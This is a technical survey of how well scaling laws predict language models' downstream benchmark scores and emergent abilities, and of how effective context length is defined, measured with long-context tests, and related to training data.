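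*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a similar law, with a floor added, to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens gave a closer fit overall, but the error was comparatively large for the checkpoint with the most compute, which is most like the models whose scores developers would want to forecast.

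#### Averages over many tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They related the error rate, the share of questions answered wrongly, to loss through the equation

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL),

with constants ε, k and γ fitted to the smaller models. They then predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, using experiments that took a twentieth of its compute. The prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value for one training collection, 0.14% for another and 2.94% for the third.

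Predictions for individual tasks were far worse. The predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26% for the collection with the best average forecast and by about 80% for the other two. An average over 17 tasks is easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but it is a poor measure of any one ability. The researchers also kept only the 17 tasks, out of 46, on which a model with about 154 million parameters had beaten chance by at least ten points. This left out the tasks where small models showed little or no progress.

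The 0.05% result also depended heavily on one model with 1.4 billion parameters. When Gadre and colleagues left it out of the fit, the error rose to 10.64%. Forecasting loss took much less compute. They predicted the loss of a model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using experiments that took 1/300 of the compute needed to train it.

#### Individual tasks

Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy on individual tasks. They trained a ladder of models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The 16 runs together took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The forecasts were within two points of the true accuracy for both targets on four of the eight tasks, including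 HellaSwag and MMLU. Across all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

The forecasts were worst for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school-level science questions, where predicted accuracy was off by about 17% of its true value. Most of the error came from the first step, which overestimated task loss. For this test, loss on web text was a better intermediate measure than task loss.

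Bhagia and colleagues also found a way to identify in advance which tasks are hard to forecast. They measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of one small model. Tasks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the check takes very little compute.

#### Skipping the loss

Some researchers think the intermediate loss does more harm than good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute with

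−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the equation to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average relative error was about 2%, against 6% to 7% for two-step methods. They blame the way errors in the first step carry over into the second.

The comparison may flatter the direct law, whose average error is 4.7% in the paper's breakdown of all 12 benchmarks and 9.7% on GSM8K. The equation also assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter. A version with separate terms,

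−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β,

had an average error of 6.4% on held-out runs, some of which had much more compute or more tokens per parameter than the runs in the fit.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from N and D in a single step, the average error exceeded 30 points. This is probably partly because they extrapolated further, to targets that used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder. They also used a different equation from Krajewski and colleagues, whose equation has only two constants and cannot predict a score above 100%. No one has yet compared the two approaches over the longer distance with the same equations, so the evidence favours direct prediction only for modest extrapolations.

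### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Successful forecasts tend to involve tasks that researchers selected for their predictable scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell.

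The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks. Most of the models were small, and some of the tasks without a trend might show one over a wider range of loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho give the example of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Models from another study, DataDecide, seemed to show no trend on it, but Gadre and colleagues' models showed one because their losses covered a wider range.

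Other changes in setup altered the trend in ways that more data might not correct. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the score fluctuated as loss changed in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved steadily in DataDecide. The two studies shared some training text but differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices.

The relationship between loss and task score also depends on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on two different collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag when loss was measured on general web text, but one collection looked much better than the other when loss was measured on computer code. Switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. A developer who used loss curves to choose training data for CoQA could therefore make the opposite choice after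 changing only the text used to measure loss.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models give to incorrect choices, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose further training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20, and that of the most likely wrong answer from 0.08 to 0.25. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61 nats, but the model now chooses the wrong one. Including the wrong answers in the intermediate loss may not help. When Bhagia and colleagues tried it, their forecast error on MMLU for the smaller target rose from 1.3% to 18.3%.

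#### A test of the second step alone

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, isolated the error in the second step by giving the sigmoid the model's true average loss at each future checkpoint. Its accuracy predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 points over 66 tasks, an error that better loss forecasts would not have reduced. The error was about four times as large on model families unlike those in the fit as on new runs of familiar models.

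An alternative to the sigmoid is a small neural network trained on the histories of other models. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that model assigned to 256,000 individual words of validation text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 points. It correctly picked the better of two competing models 76.6% of the time, about a fifth more often than the sigmoid did.

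To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers trained one version of the network on the earlier scores alone and another on those scores plus average probabilities over the validation text. Adding the averages made the predictions worse on eight of ten standard benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.9 points with scores alone, 1.8 with the averages and 0.5 with the individual probabilities. The individual probabilities preserve differences between models that are lost in the average.

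The network needs early scores from the target model, so developers can use it to monitor a run already under way but not to decide before training how many tokens to train on. They can use the ladder for that decision, although its error is larger on most tasks.

### Sudden abilities

On some tasks, small models score no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, but larger models do much better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems below 13 billion parameters, which corresponds to about 2 × 10²² training operations.

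Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be at fault. A later model of the same general kind, with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance without the changes they had proposed.

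The two-step method fails on such tasks because every small model lies on the flat part of the sigmoid. A curve that starts to rise just below the lowest observed loss fits the points as well as one that starts to rise at a much lower loss or never rises.

#### The case for harsh metrics

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong token. If a model predicts each token correctly with probability *p*, and the answer has ten tokens, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

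| Probability per token | Loss per token (nats) | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The model improves at every step, but most of the rise in the exact-match score comes late. Small test sets can also hide early progress. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100.

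Wei and colleagues had already found, on six emergent tasks, that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought harsh scoring did not fully explain the jumps in score, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. They also could not use the loss to predict at what scale the score would start to rise.

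Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the harsh metric but measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem up to about 100,000 times, until it succeeds once or twice. Dividing successes by attempts gives an estimate of the pass rate. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had pass rates of around one in 100,000, and these rose steadily with model size. By extrapolating these rates, the researchers predicted the HumanEval score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.05%.

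This is strong evidence that some apparent jumps are only measurement failures. On some other tasks, however, the pass rate rose faster than the scaling law predicts, even when measured this finely. PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will pass a quarter of the time.

#### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 benchmarks, the score improved smoothly from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, it stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold was the same for models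 with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

Du and colleagues tested the argument about metrics by scoring MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, in two smoother ways. The probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but they caution that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random guess has an expected Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, so a model can halve its score by becoming less overconfident, without learning any of the answers.

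The late rise in MMLU scores may still have more to do with the test's format than with the knowledge it covers. When Bhagia and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the full text of each answer, models with at most 1.3 billion parameters gave enough signal for a good forecast. They report that models cannot answer by choosing the letter of a listed option until they have several billion parameters, so small models may know something about the subject before they can handle that format.

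Harsh scoring therefore explains jumps well on tests with long exact answers, but less well on multiple-choice exams. Plotting abilities against loss explains why a smaller model trained on more tokens can have an ability that a larger one lacks, which plotting them against model size cannot. Wei and colleagues did not plot abilities against training tokens because many model families were trained on the same number of tokens at every size. Neither explanation lets a developer predict a jump in advance, since Du and colleagues found their threshold by training models past it. That threshold, a loss of 2.2, also applies only to their text and tokenizer.

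The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that smooth metrics remove some jumps but that others persist. In some experiments, runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs can then change gradually even though individual runs jump. For such a task, a forecast for a single large run would have to give the probability that the run will have the ability.

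### When equal loss means equal ability

In Du and colleagues' experiments, models with the same loss had about the same score on each of the 12 benchmarks, whatever their size and number of training tokens. This makes the two-step method possible. If a large model trained briefly and a small model trained for longer had the same loss but different scores, no single curve could relate loss to score.

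Lourie and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity–capability correspondence. They tested it on small transformers with two different arrangements of normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. On several tasks easy enough for small models, accuracy followed the same curve against loss for both designs. When two designs share a curve, a developer who only wants to pick the better one can compare their losses without forecasting task scores.

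The match depends on the training data. For example, *LLMs on the Line* reports results for two Llama models with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a broader collection of web text. The table shows task losses on the correct answers, so lower is better.

| Training text | Average loss on five validation sets | Average task loss | MMLU | PIQA |
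|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |

The two models have identical average validation losses, but the one trained on educational pages is far better at predicting answers to exam questions. The other is slightly better on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects. By contrast, a Mamba model, whose architecture doesn't use attention, had an average task loss of 3.88 after training on FineWeb-Edu, close to the Llama model's 4.04.

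Average loss covers many kinds of text, so two models can have the same average but different strengths. If half the validation text is code and half is prose, a model with losses of 1.0 on code and 3.0 on prose has the same average as one with 2.0 on both, but it is probably the better programmer. When the training data are fixed, models tend to improve on the different kinds of text together, so the average is a good guide to each of them. *LLMs on the Line* suggests that common architectures may learn very similar representations from the same data. Changing the training mixture can change the losses on code and prose even if their average stays the same.

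Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, described how loss on one text translates into loss on another with the equation

L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁.

L₀ is the loss on the training text, and E₀ is its floor. L₁ is the loss on the other text or task, and E₁ is the lowest value it could reach with unlimited training on the original text. K and κ are fitted constants. For models trained on ordinary web pages and tested on code, further reductions in L₀ brought smaller and smaller reductions in L₁, and E₁ could be well above the floor for a model trained on code itself, a gap that more tokens of the same web text would not close. In an extreme case, Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, and the models' scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance.

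Different training text probably also contributed to the sigmoid's large errors on unfamiliar model families in the 2026 test by Hu and colleagues. Developers who change their data mixture therefore need to refit both steps, though they may not have to start from scratch. Brandfonbrener and colleagues translated an existing loss law to a new dataset with as few as eight new training runs, and the translated law predicted loss substantially better than a law fitted only to those runs.

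Most of this evidence concerns the loss on correct answers, which is smoother than accuracy, and all of it comes from short inputs. *LLMs on the Line* varied the context length, but only up to about 3,000 tokens. Long-context continued pretraining changes both the data and the sequence length, so a match between average loss and ability on short inputs gives little reason to expect one on long inputs.

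## What is effective context length, and how is it measured?

Effective context length, the longest input on which a model still passes, depends on three things: the model M, the task T and the pass mark s. If S(n) is the model's score on the task with inputs of n tokens, then

L_eff(M, T, s) = the largest n for which S(m) ≥ s at every tested length m up to n.

The condition applies to every tested length because scores fluctuate. A model that fails at 64,000 tokens but barely passes at 128,000 has an effective length below 64,000. The blogger nrehiew, in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, likewise requires performance to stay "high and stable" up to the length in question.

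The table below applies three pass marks to 2026 scores on two tests. In GraphWalks, the model follows the links of a network outward from a starting point or, in the "parents" version, lists the points that link directly to a given one. In MRCR, the model must copy out a specified one of eight similar passages from a long conversation. The GraphWalks scores come from the blog Agentpedia, which reports Anthropic's published figures, and the MRCR scores come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. K means a thousand tokens and M a million.

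| Model and test | Score by input length | Longest input passed at 90% | At 80% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GraphWalks search | 85.9 at 256K, 68.1 at 1M | under 256K | 256K | 256K |
| Claude Mythos 5, GraphWalks search | 91.1 at 256K, 79.4 at 1M | 256K | 256K | 1M |
| Claude Mythos 5, GraphWalks parents | 97.5 at 1M | 1M | 1M | 1M |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MRCR | 91.5 at 256K–512K, 73.8 at 512K–1M | 512K | 512K | 1M |
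| GPT-6 Astra, MRCR | 100.0 at 256K–512K, 96.3 at 512K–1M | 1M | 1M | 1M |

On the search task, Mythos 5 has an effective length of 256K if the pass mark is 80% and 1M if it is 70%. On the parents task, it passes at 1M under all three pass marks.

The table also exaggerates some differences because the testers used only a few input lengths. For example, Mythos 5 missed the 80% pass mark at 1M tokens by 0.6 points. If its score falls linearly with the logarithm of input length, which we can't check with only two scores, it drops below 90% at roughly 300,000 tokens and below 80% at roughly 950,000. Lowering the pass mark from 90% to 80% would then triple the effective length.

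### Choosing the pass mark

A fixed mark such as 80% is easy to understand, but it mixes the effect of length with the difficulty of the task. In nrehiew's LongCodeEdit-Hard test, a model has to find and repair one faulty function among many. Models scored only 60% to 70% with inputs of 8,000 tokens. Under an 80% mark, they would all have effective lengths below 8,000 tokens, even though the main obstacle at that length is probably how hard the bugs are to spot.

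One remedy is to set the threshold relative to the model's own score on short inputs. If the threshold is 90% of that score, a model that scores 65% on short inputs passes at any length where it scores at least 58.5%. But a relative threshold can make weak models look better than they are. A model that scores 30% at every length never drops below its threshold, so its effective length equals the longest input tested.

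Epoch AI compared models released up to June 2025 by their effective length, the longest input at which they still scored 80% on two long-context benchmarks. GPT-4.1 had a window of a million tokens but an effective length of only about 2,400. Llama 4 Scout had a window of ten million tokens and an effective length of about 460. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same window as GPT-4.1 but an effective length of about 877,000.

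These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's figure for Gemma 3 12B is 30 tokens, which is too short to hold a question and an accompanying passage, so the low figures were presumably extrapolated from a fitted curve. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both dated March 2025 in their identifiers, have effective lengths of 122,505 and 13,643 tokens. If they are the same model, the measurement alone can vary ninefold.

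### What the tests demand

nrehiew divides a long-context task into two stages: the model works out which parts of the input are relevant, then does something with them. Many tests make the first stage harder by adding text and leave the second trivial.

#### Needle-in-a-haystack

In the original needle-in-a-haystack test, both stages are easy. The tester hides a sentence in a long text, often a series of essays, and asks the model for the fact in that sentence. In an example that nrehiew quotes, a sentence giving a "special magic number" interrupts an essay about starting a company in a bad economy. The sentence is out of place and shares most of its words with the question, so the model only has to match words and copy the answer.

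A model that scores low because it cannot find such a sentence will struggle with anything else that far back, but a high score shows only that the model can reach distant text. The test is still useful when developers replace standard attention with a form that needs less computation, because the model might lose access to part of its input.

#### RULER

RULER, which Nvidia researchers published in 2024, extends the idea to 13 tasks. Eight are needle tests, some with several needles or with decoys. In the other five, the model must trace a value through a chain of assignments (x1 = 123, x2 = x1, x3 = x2), pick out the most common words in a long list, or answer ordinary reading questions padded with irrelevant documents.

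RULER's passing threshold is an average score of 85.6%, which Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, achieved on inputs of 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words). A model with an effective length of 128K on RULER therefore does at least as well on 128,000 tokens as Llama-2-7B did on 4,000. Using the same threshold for every model makes comparisons easy, but a strong model can lose more than ten points between short and long inputs and still pass.

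The average also hides weaknesses. A model with perfect scores on the eight needle tasks can pass with an average of only 63% on the other five. Some of the reading questions, as nrehiew points out, come from a 2018 dataset that leading models had effectively mastered by 2025. A high RULER score is good evidence of retrieval but weaker evidence of reasoning.

#### NoLiMa

NoLiMa removes most of the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence needed to answer it. For example, the question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the only clue in the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to connect the two using the fact that the museum is in Helsinki, either while reading a long text or when looking back over it.

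A high score shows that the model can find information by its meaning, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may have missed the sentence or may lack outside knowledge about the museum. According to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require such knowledge.

Chroma separated the two explanations by writing eight needles for one question, some worded more like the question than others, and testing 18 models on each needle at eight input lengths. On short inputs, the models did well even with the least similar needles, so they could connect those needles to the question. As the researchers added irrelevant text, scores fell, and fell faster for the less similar needles. The questions and needles stayed the same, so the added length must have caused the decline. Chroma sells retrieval software and benefits if customers distrust long inputs,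 but it designed the experiment well and published its code.

#### Multi-round coreference

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) gives the model a long conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests. The model then has to repeat one of the replies, such as the second poem about tapirs. In OpenAI's version, a single model wrote all the replies, so the right poem does not stand out by its style, and the model being tested has to tell the poems apart and keep track of their order. The test gets harder with more of these similar requests, called needles, and the version OpenAI now reports has eight.

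A high score is much stronger evidence than passing a single-needle test, because word matching alone cannot distinguish the second poem from the fifth. But after finding the passage, the model only has to copy it. nrehiew contrasts this with a request to find the mistake in a financial report, where the request does not specify what the relevant passage looks like.

MRCR's scoring is also lenient, giving partial credit according to how closely the answer matches the original, so an average of 96% does not mean that 96% of the copies were perfect. On nrehiew's own similar copying test, counting only exact copies lowered even the best models' scores by about 6%.

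#### GraphWalks

GraphWalks fills the input with a list of links between points named with meaningless strings of hexadecimal digits. In the search task, the model starts at one point, finds the points linked from it, then the points linked from those, and so on. The relevant links may be anywhere in the list. Each step depends on the last, so if the model misses an early link, it also misses every point reachable only through that link.

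The parents task needs one pass through the list, with no chain of steps, which makes a large difference to scores at the same input length. For inputs of 256K to 1M tokens, Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.7% on the parents task and 80.0% on the search task, according to *Section 6*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's tests.

The usual GraphWalks score is F1, which penalises both missing points and wrong ones. If the correct answer has ten points and the model lists ten, eight of them correct, its F1 is 80%. A model can therefore score 80% while getting few answers completely right.

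A high GraphWalks score on a long input is impressive because the model has to combine information from many places. A drop in the score is harder to interpret because, as Chroma notes, a longer input means a larger graph, which makes the task itself harder. The effective length on GraphWalks therefore reflects both how well the model handles long inputs and how hard the task becomes. The names of the graph's nodes also have no meaning, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model understands prose.

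#### Documents and code

Tests on real material are closer to what people use long inputs for. LongBench v2 has questions about code repositories, structured data and long dialogues. Fiction.Live has questions about stories, and the answers depend on more than any single sentence. In LoCoDiff, the model is given a series of edits to a file and must produce the final version, so it can't ignore any part of the input.

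nrehiew's main test, LongCodeEdit, joins many Python functions together and makes two subtle changes to one of them, such as turning "<" into "<=". The model has to find the faulty function and fix it so that it passes its tests. In 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept up their performance to 128K, the longest input in the test. Grok 4 Fast, which accepted two million tokens, managed only between 32K and 64K.

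A high score on such a test is good evidence that the model can do similar work on similar material. It is less certain that the model did so by reading the input, because it may have seen a published story or repository during training. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) proposes measuring the value of a context as the average result with it minus the average result with a stated baseline in its place. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions about a famous novel without the text and 85% with it, the text has added 25 points, and only those 25 points can be evidence of long-context ability.

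### The strongest models in late 2026

The leading models have almost solved retrieval at up to a million tokens. On eight-needle MRCR, GPT-6 Astra made no errors between 256K and 512K tokens and scored 96.3% between 512K and 1M, where its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. These are the best results at any reasoning setting. The last range is wide, so scores at exactly a million tokens could differ.

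Following chains of links at this length is harder. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 79.4% on the GraphWalks search task at 1M tokens, compared with 68.1% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2* covers mainly coding, science and office work and has no long-context test.

Models also have more room to improve at reasoning over long inputs than at copying from them. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of collected independent test results, lists the model's score on long-context reasoning as 81%. Because this is a single overall score, it does not show the input length at which the model's accuracy begins to fall.

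The figures for Google's models are older and less reliable, and they predate Gemini 4. CodingFleet, a company blog, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% on MRCR between 128K and 256K but only 26.3% at 1M. It also lists the 26.3% under a different model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Context windows of a million tokens are now common among leading models, though part of the window may be reserved for the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts at most 922,000 as input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Its effective context length therefore cannot exceed 922,000 tokens on any task.

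### What a forecast has to specify

Forecasting effective context length from training tokens requires a function S(D, n) that gives the score of a model trained on D tokens and tested on inputs of length n. The effective length for a given D is the input length at which the score falls to the pass mark. The same function also gives the number of training tokens required to handle a given n, which is the D at which the score rises to the pass mark. The scaling laws for loss in the earlier sections have no term for n.

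A forecast of effective context length is testable if it specifies the model, the task and the passing score. For example, it could predict that a model with a stated size and training budget will score at least 90% on eight-needle MRCR at every length up to 512K tokens. "This model will handle 500,000 tokens" is too vague to test because it specifies neither a task nor a passing score.

Forecasts of effective length can be more precise when scores fall steeply as the input grows. Mythos 5 loses about six points on the GraphWalks search task each time the input doubles, so forecasting its score three points too high would overestimate its effective length by about 40%. On a task where scores collapse suddenly, the same error would barely change the estimated length.

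Tests with few samples are noisy. nrehiew used 20 samples at each length, which gives a standard error of about nine points when the true score is 80%. If accuracy falls slowly as length increases, an error of that size could easily change the measured effective length by a factor of two or more.

GPT-6 Astra scores above 90% on MRCR at the longest inputs OpenAI reported, so its effective length at that threshold is at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer it would be with a larger window. Researchers fitting a scaling law to such results have to treat them as lower bounds, or the law will predict that progress has stopped.

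Effective context length depends on a model's settings as well as its training. Epoch AI lists four models in both a standard version and one labelled "8k", which probably means the model can use up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. The 8k versions had effective lengths between four and eight times those of the standard versions; for Claude Sonnet 4, the length rose from about 2,600 tokens to 13,500. If that reading of the label is right, the gain required no additional training tokens.

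Software around a model can let it use text from outside its context window. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its window fills up and search earlier windows. Qiu separates failures to give a model the relevant information from the model's failures to use it. Effective context length measures only the second kind, so a product may work with far more text than its model's effective length suggests.

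Long-context scores do not always improve from one release to the next. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering but worse at retrieving several needles from a long input. CodingFleet reports that the MRCR score at 1M tokens fell from 76% to 32.2%. A newer model has not necessarily trained on more long text, so this drop does not contradict a scaling law in training tokens. But anyone who extrapolated from Anthropic's earlier releases, or from the model's progress in programming, would have predicted a rise.

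## How does a model learn to use distant text as training proceeds?

A language model usually predicts the thousandth token of a text better than the tenth because it can use more preceding text. Kaplan and colleagues measured this by calculating the loss separately at each position in their 1,024-token sequences. For a model of a given size, the loss fell roughly as a power law in the position. They also tracked these losses during training and found that the model learns short-range patterns before longer-range ones.

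Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text to use. But on the first few tokens, fairly small models trained on eight-token sequences could beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token sequences, because the small models used all their capacity for very short contexts. Kaplan and colleagues were unsure whether the power law comes from language itself, where correlations between words weaken with distance, or from the architecture and training method.

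### Loss and context length

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, extended the measurement to 32,768 tokens. They took Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, trained each on another 400 billion tokens in long sequences, and fitted

L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ.

Here c is the context length and γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited context. The constants differ for each model size. For the largest model, 2^(−β) is about 0.7, so each doubling of the context removes about 30% of the loss above γ. If that model's loss is 0.100 nats above γ with 4,096 tokens of context, it will be 0.070 above with 8,192, 0.049 with 16,384 and 0.034 with 32,768. Larger models had larger values of β, so each doubling removed a larger share of their loss above γ.

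The equation has no term for training tokens. Every model in the fit had the same 400 billion tokens of extra training, so the results do not show how the curve changes as training continues. More training might not have helped without a change to the model. In early experiments, Xiong and colleagues tested whether models could repeat the first sentence of an input, and found that they could not use text more than about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on long sequences. They attributed this to Llama 2's position encoding, which weakened attention to distant tokens, and changed one of its settings to reduce the effect.

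### How the usable range grows with data

Cagnetta and colleagues, who predict the data exponent from the statistics of a text, do have a formula for how far back a model can look after training on D tokens. They start from the correlation between tokens that are n positions apart, which weakens roughly as n^(−δ). An estimate of this correlation from D tokens has a random error proportional to D^(−1/2). A model can learn from the correlation only if it stands out from the error, so the longest usable distance n* satisfies

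n*^(−δ) ≈ D^(−1/2), which gives n* ∝ D^(1/(2δ)).

Doubling the usable distance therefore requires 2^(2δ) times as much training text. If δ were 1, doubling the distance would require four times as much text, and increasing it from 1,000 tokens to a million would require a million times as much.

To test this, the researchers trained separate models on different amounts of text and measured how well each predicted the next token from the previous n tokens. The theory implies that the curves for different values of n have the same shape, except that a longer context needs more data before the loss falls. When they rescaled the curves for simple children's stories by the predicted amounts, the curves nearly coincided. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) had already linked the usable range to the decay of correlations and confirmed the relation on two kinds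 of text.

These experiments support the idea that more data extends the range, at least for small models and short contexts. But n* measures how far back text improves predictions on average, so it is not an effective context length. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns the patterns within its range, and the researchers expect this assumption to be false for shallow networks.

### The optimal context length

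With limited training data, a longer context can make predictions worse. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, explain this by dividing the loss into two parts:

L(l, D) = R(l) + A(l, D).

R(l) is the loss of an ideal predictor that sees only the last l tokens. It falls as l grows because the extra text contains information about what comes next. Shi and colleagues estimated it by running strong models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, on web text with different amounts of context. The results fitted C₀ + C/l^γ, the same form as the 2023 power law.

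A(l, D) is how far the trained model falls short of the ideal predictor. It rises with l because long contexts can differ from one another in more ways than short ones, so a training set of a given size covers them more thinly. Shi and colleagues describe each context as a point in a space whose number of dimensions grows with context length. Under simple assumptions, the distance from a new point to the nearest of D training points in d dimensions shrinks roughly as D^(−1/d). More data therefore reduces the shortfall more slowly when contexts are long.

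The total loss is the sum of the ideal loss, R, and the model's shortfall, A. It is lowest at the context length where one more token would lower R by as much as it would raise A. With more training data, A is smaller and rises more slowly with length, so the minimum moves to a longer context. For example, suppose R is 3 + 4/√l at a context length of l tokens, and A is 0.01√l after training on a small dataset and 0.0025√l after training on a larger one. The total loss is then lowest at 400 tokens for the small dataset and at 1,600 tokens for the larger one.

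| Context length | Ideal loss | Total loss, small dataset | Total loss, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| 400 | 3.20 | **3.40** | 3.25 |
| 1,600 | 3.10 | 3.50 | **3.20** |
| 6,400 | 3.05 | 3.85 | 3.25 |

The best length is 400 tokens with the small dataset and 1,600 with the larger one.

To test the prediction, Shi and colleagues halved the number of layers in the smallest GPT-2 model and trained it on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text, using documents long enough to fill the longest contexts. For each amount of data, they varied the context length and measured the loss on held-out text. Each dataset had a best context length, which increased with the amount of data.

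This is good evidence that the trade-off exists in small models, but it shows little about large ones. The model had about 80 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B trained on 20,000 times as many tokens as the largest dataset. Runs on more data also had more training steps. According to the published settings, a run on 200 million tokens lasted about 2,000 steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 1,000. Some of the increase in the best length may therefore have come from longer training instead of more varied text. The theory predicts which way the best length moves but not how fast, because it does not specify how the shortfall depends on length, so a developer could not use it to calculate the best length for a trillion tokens.

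A similar trade-off can appear after training. Shi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about collections of paragraphs, each collection about 16,000 tokens long, but showed it only the end of each one. Accuracy rose as they showed more text, up to about 6,000 tokens, and then fell, even though the longer text was more likely to contain the answer. When models had to find the most common words in a list, the best length was greater for larger models. Accuracy kept improving with more text on another task, which required following a value through a chain of assignments.

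In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested sequence lengths from 512 to 16,384 tokens at a larger scale, with models of up to a billion parameters and up to 100 billion training tokens. They kept the number of training tokens the same for each length. Models trained on shorter sequences had lower perplexity and better average scores on nine standard benchmarks. However, the perplexity test gave every model only 512 tokens of context, so it could measure the harm from training on long sequences but not the benefit of having more context. The results do not show which training length is best for a model that can use its whole context.

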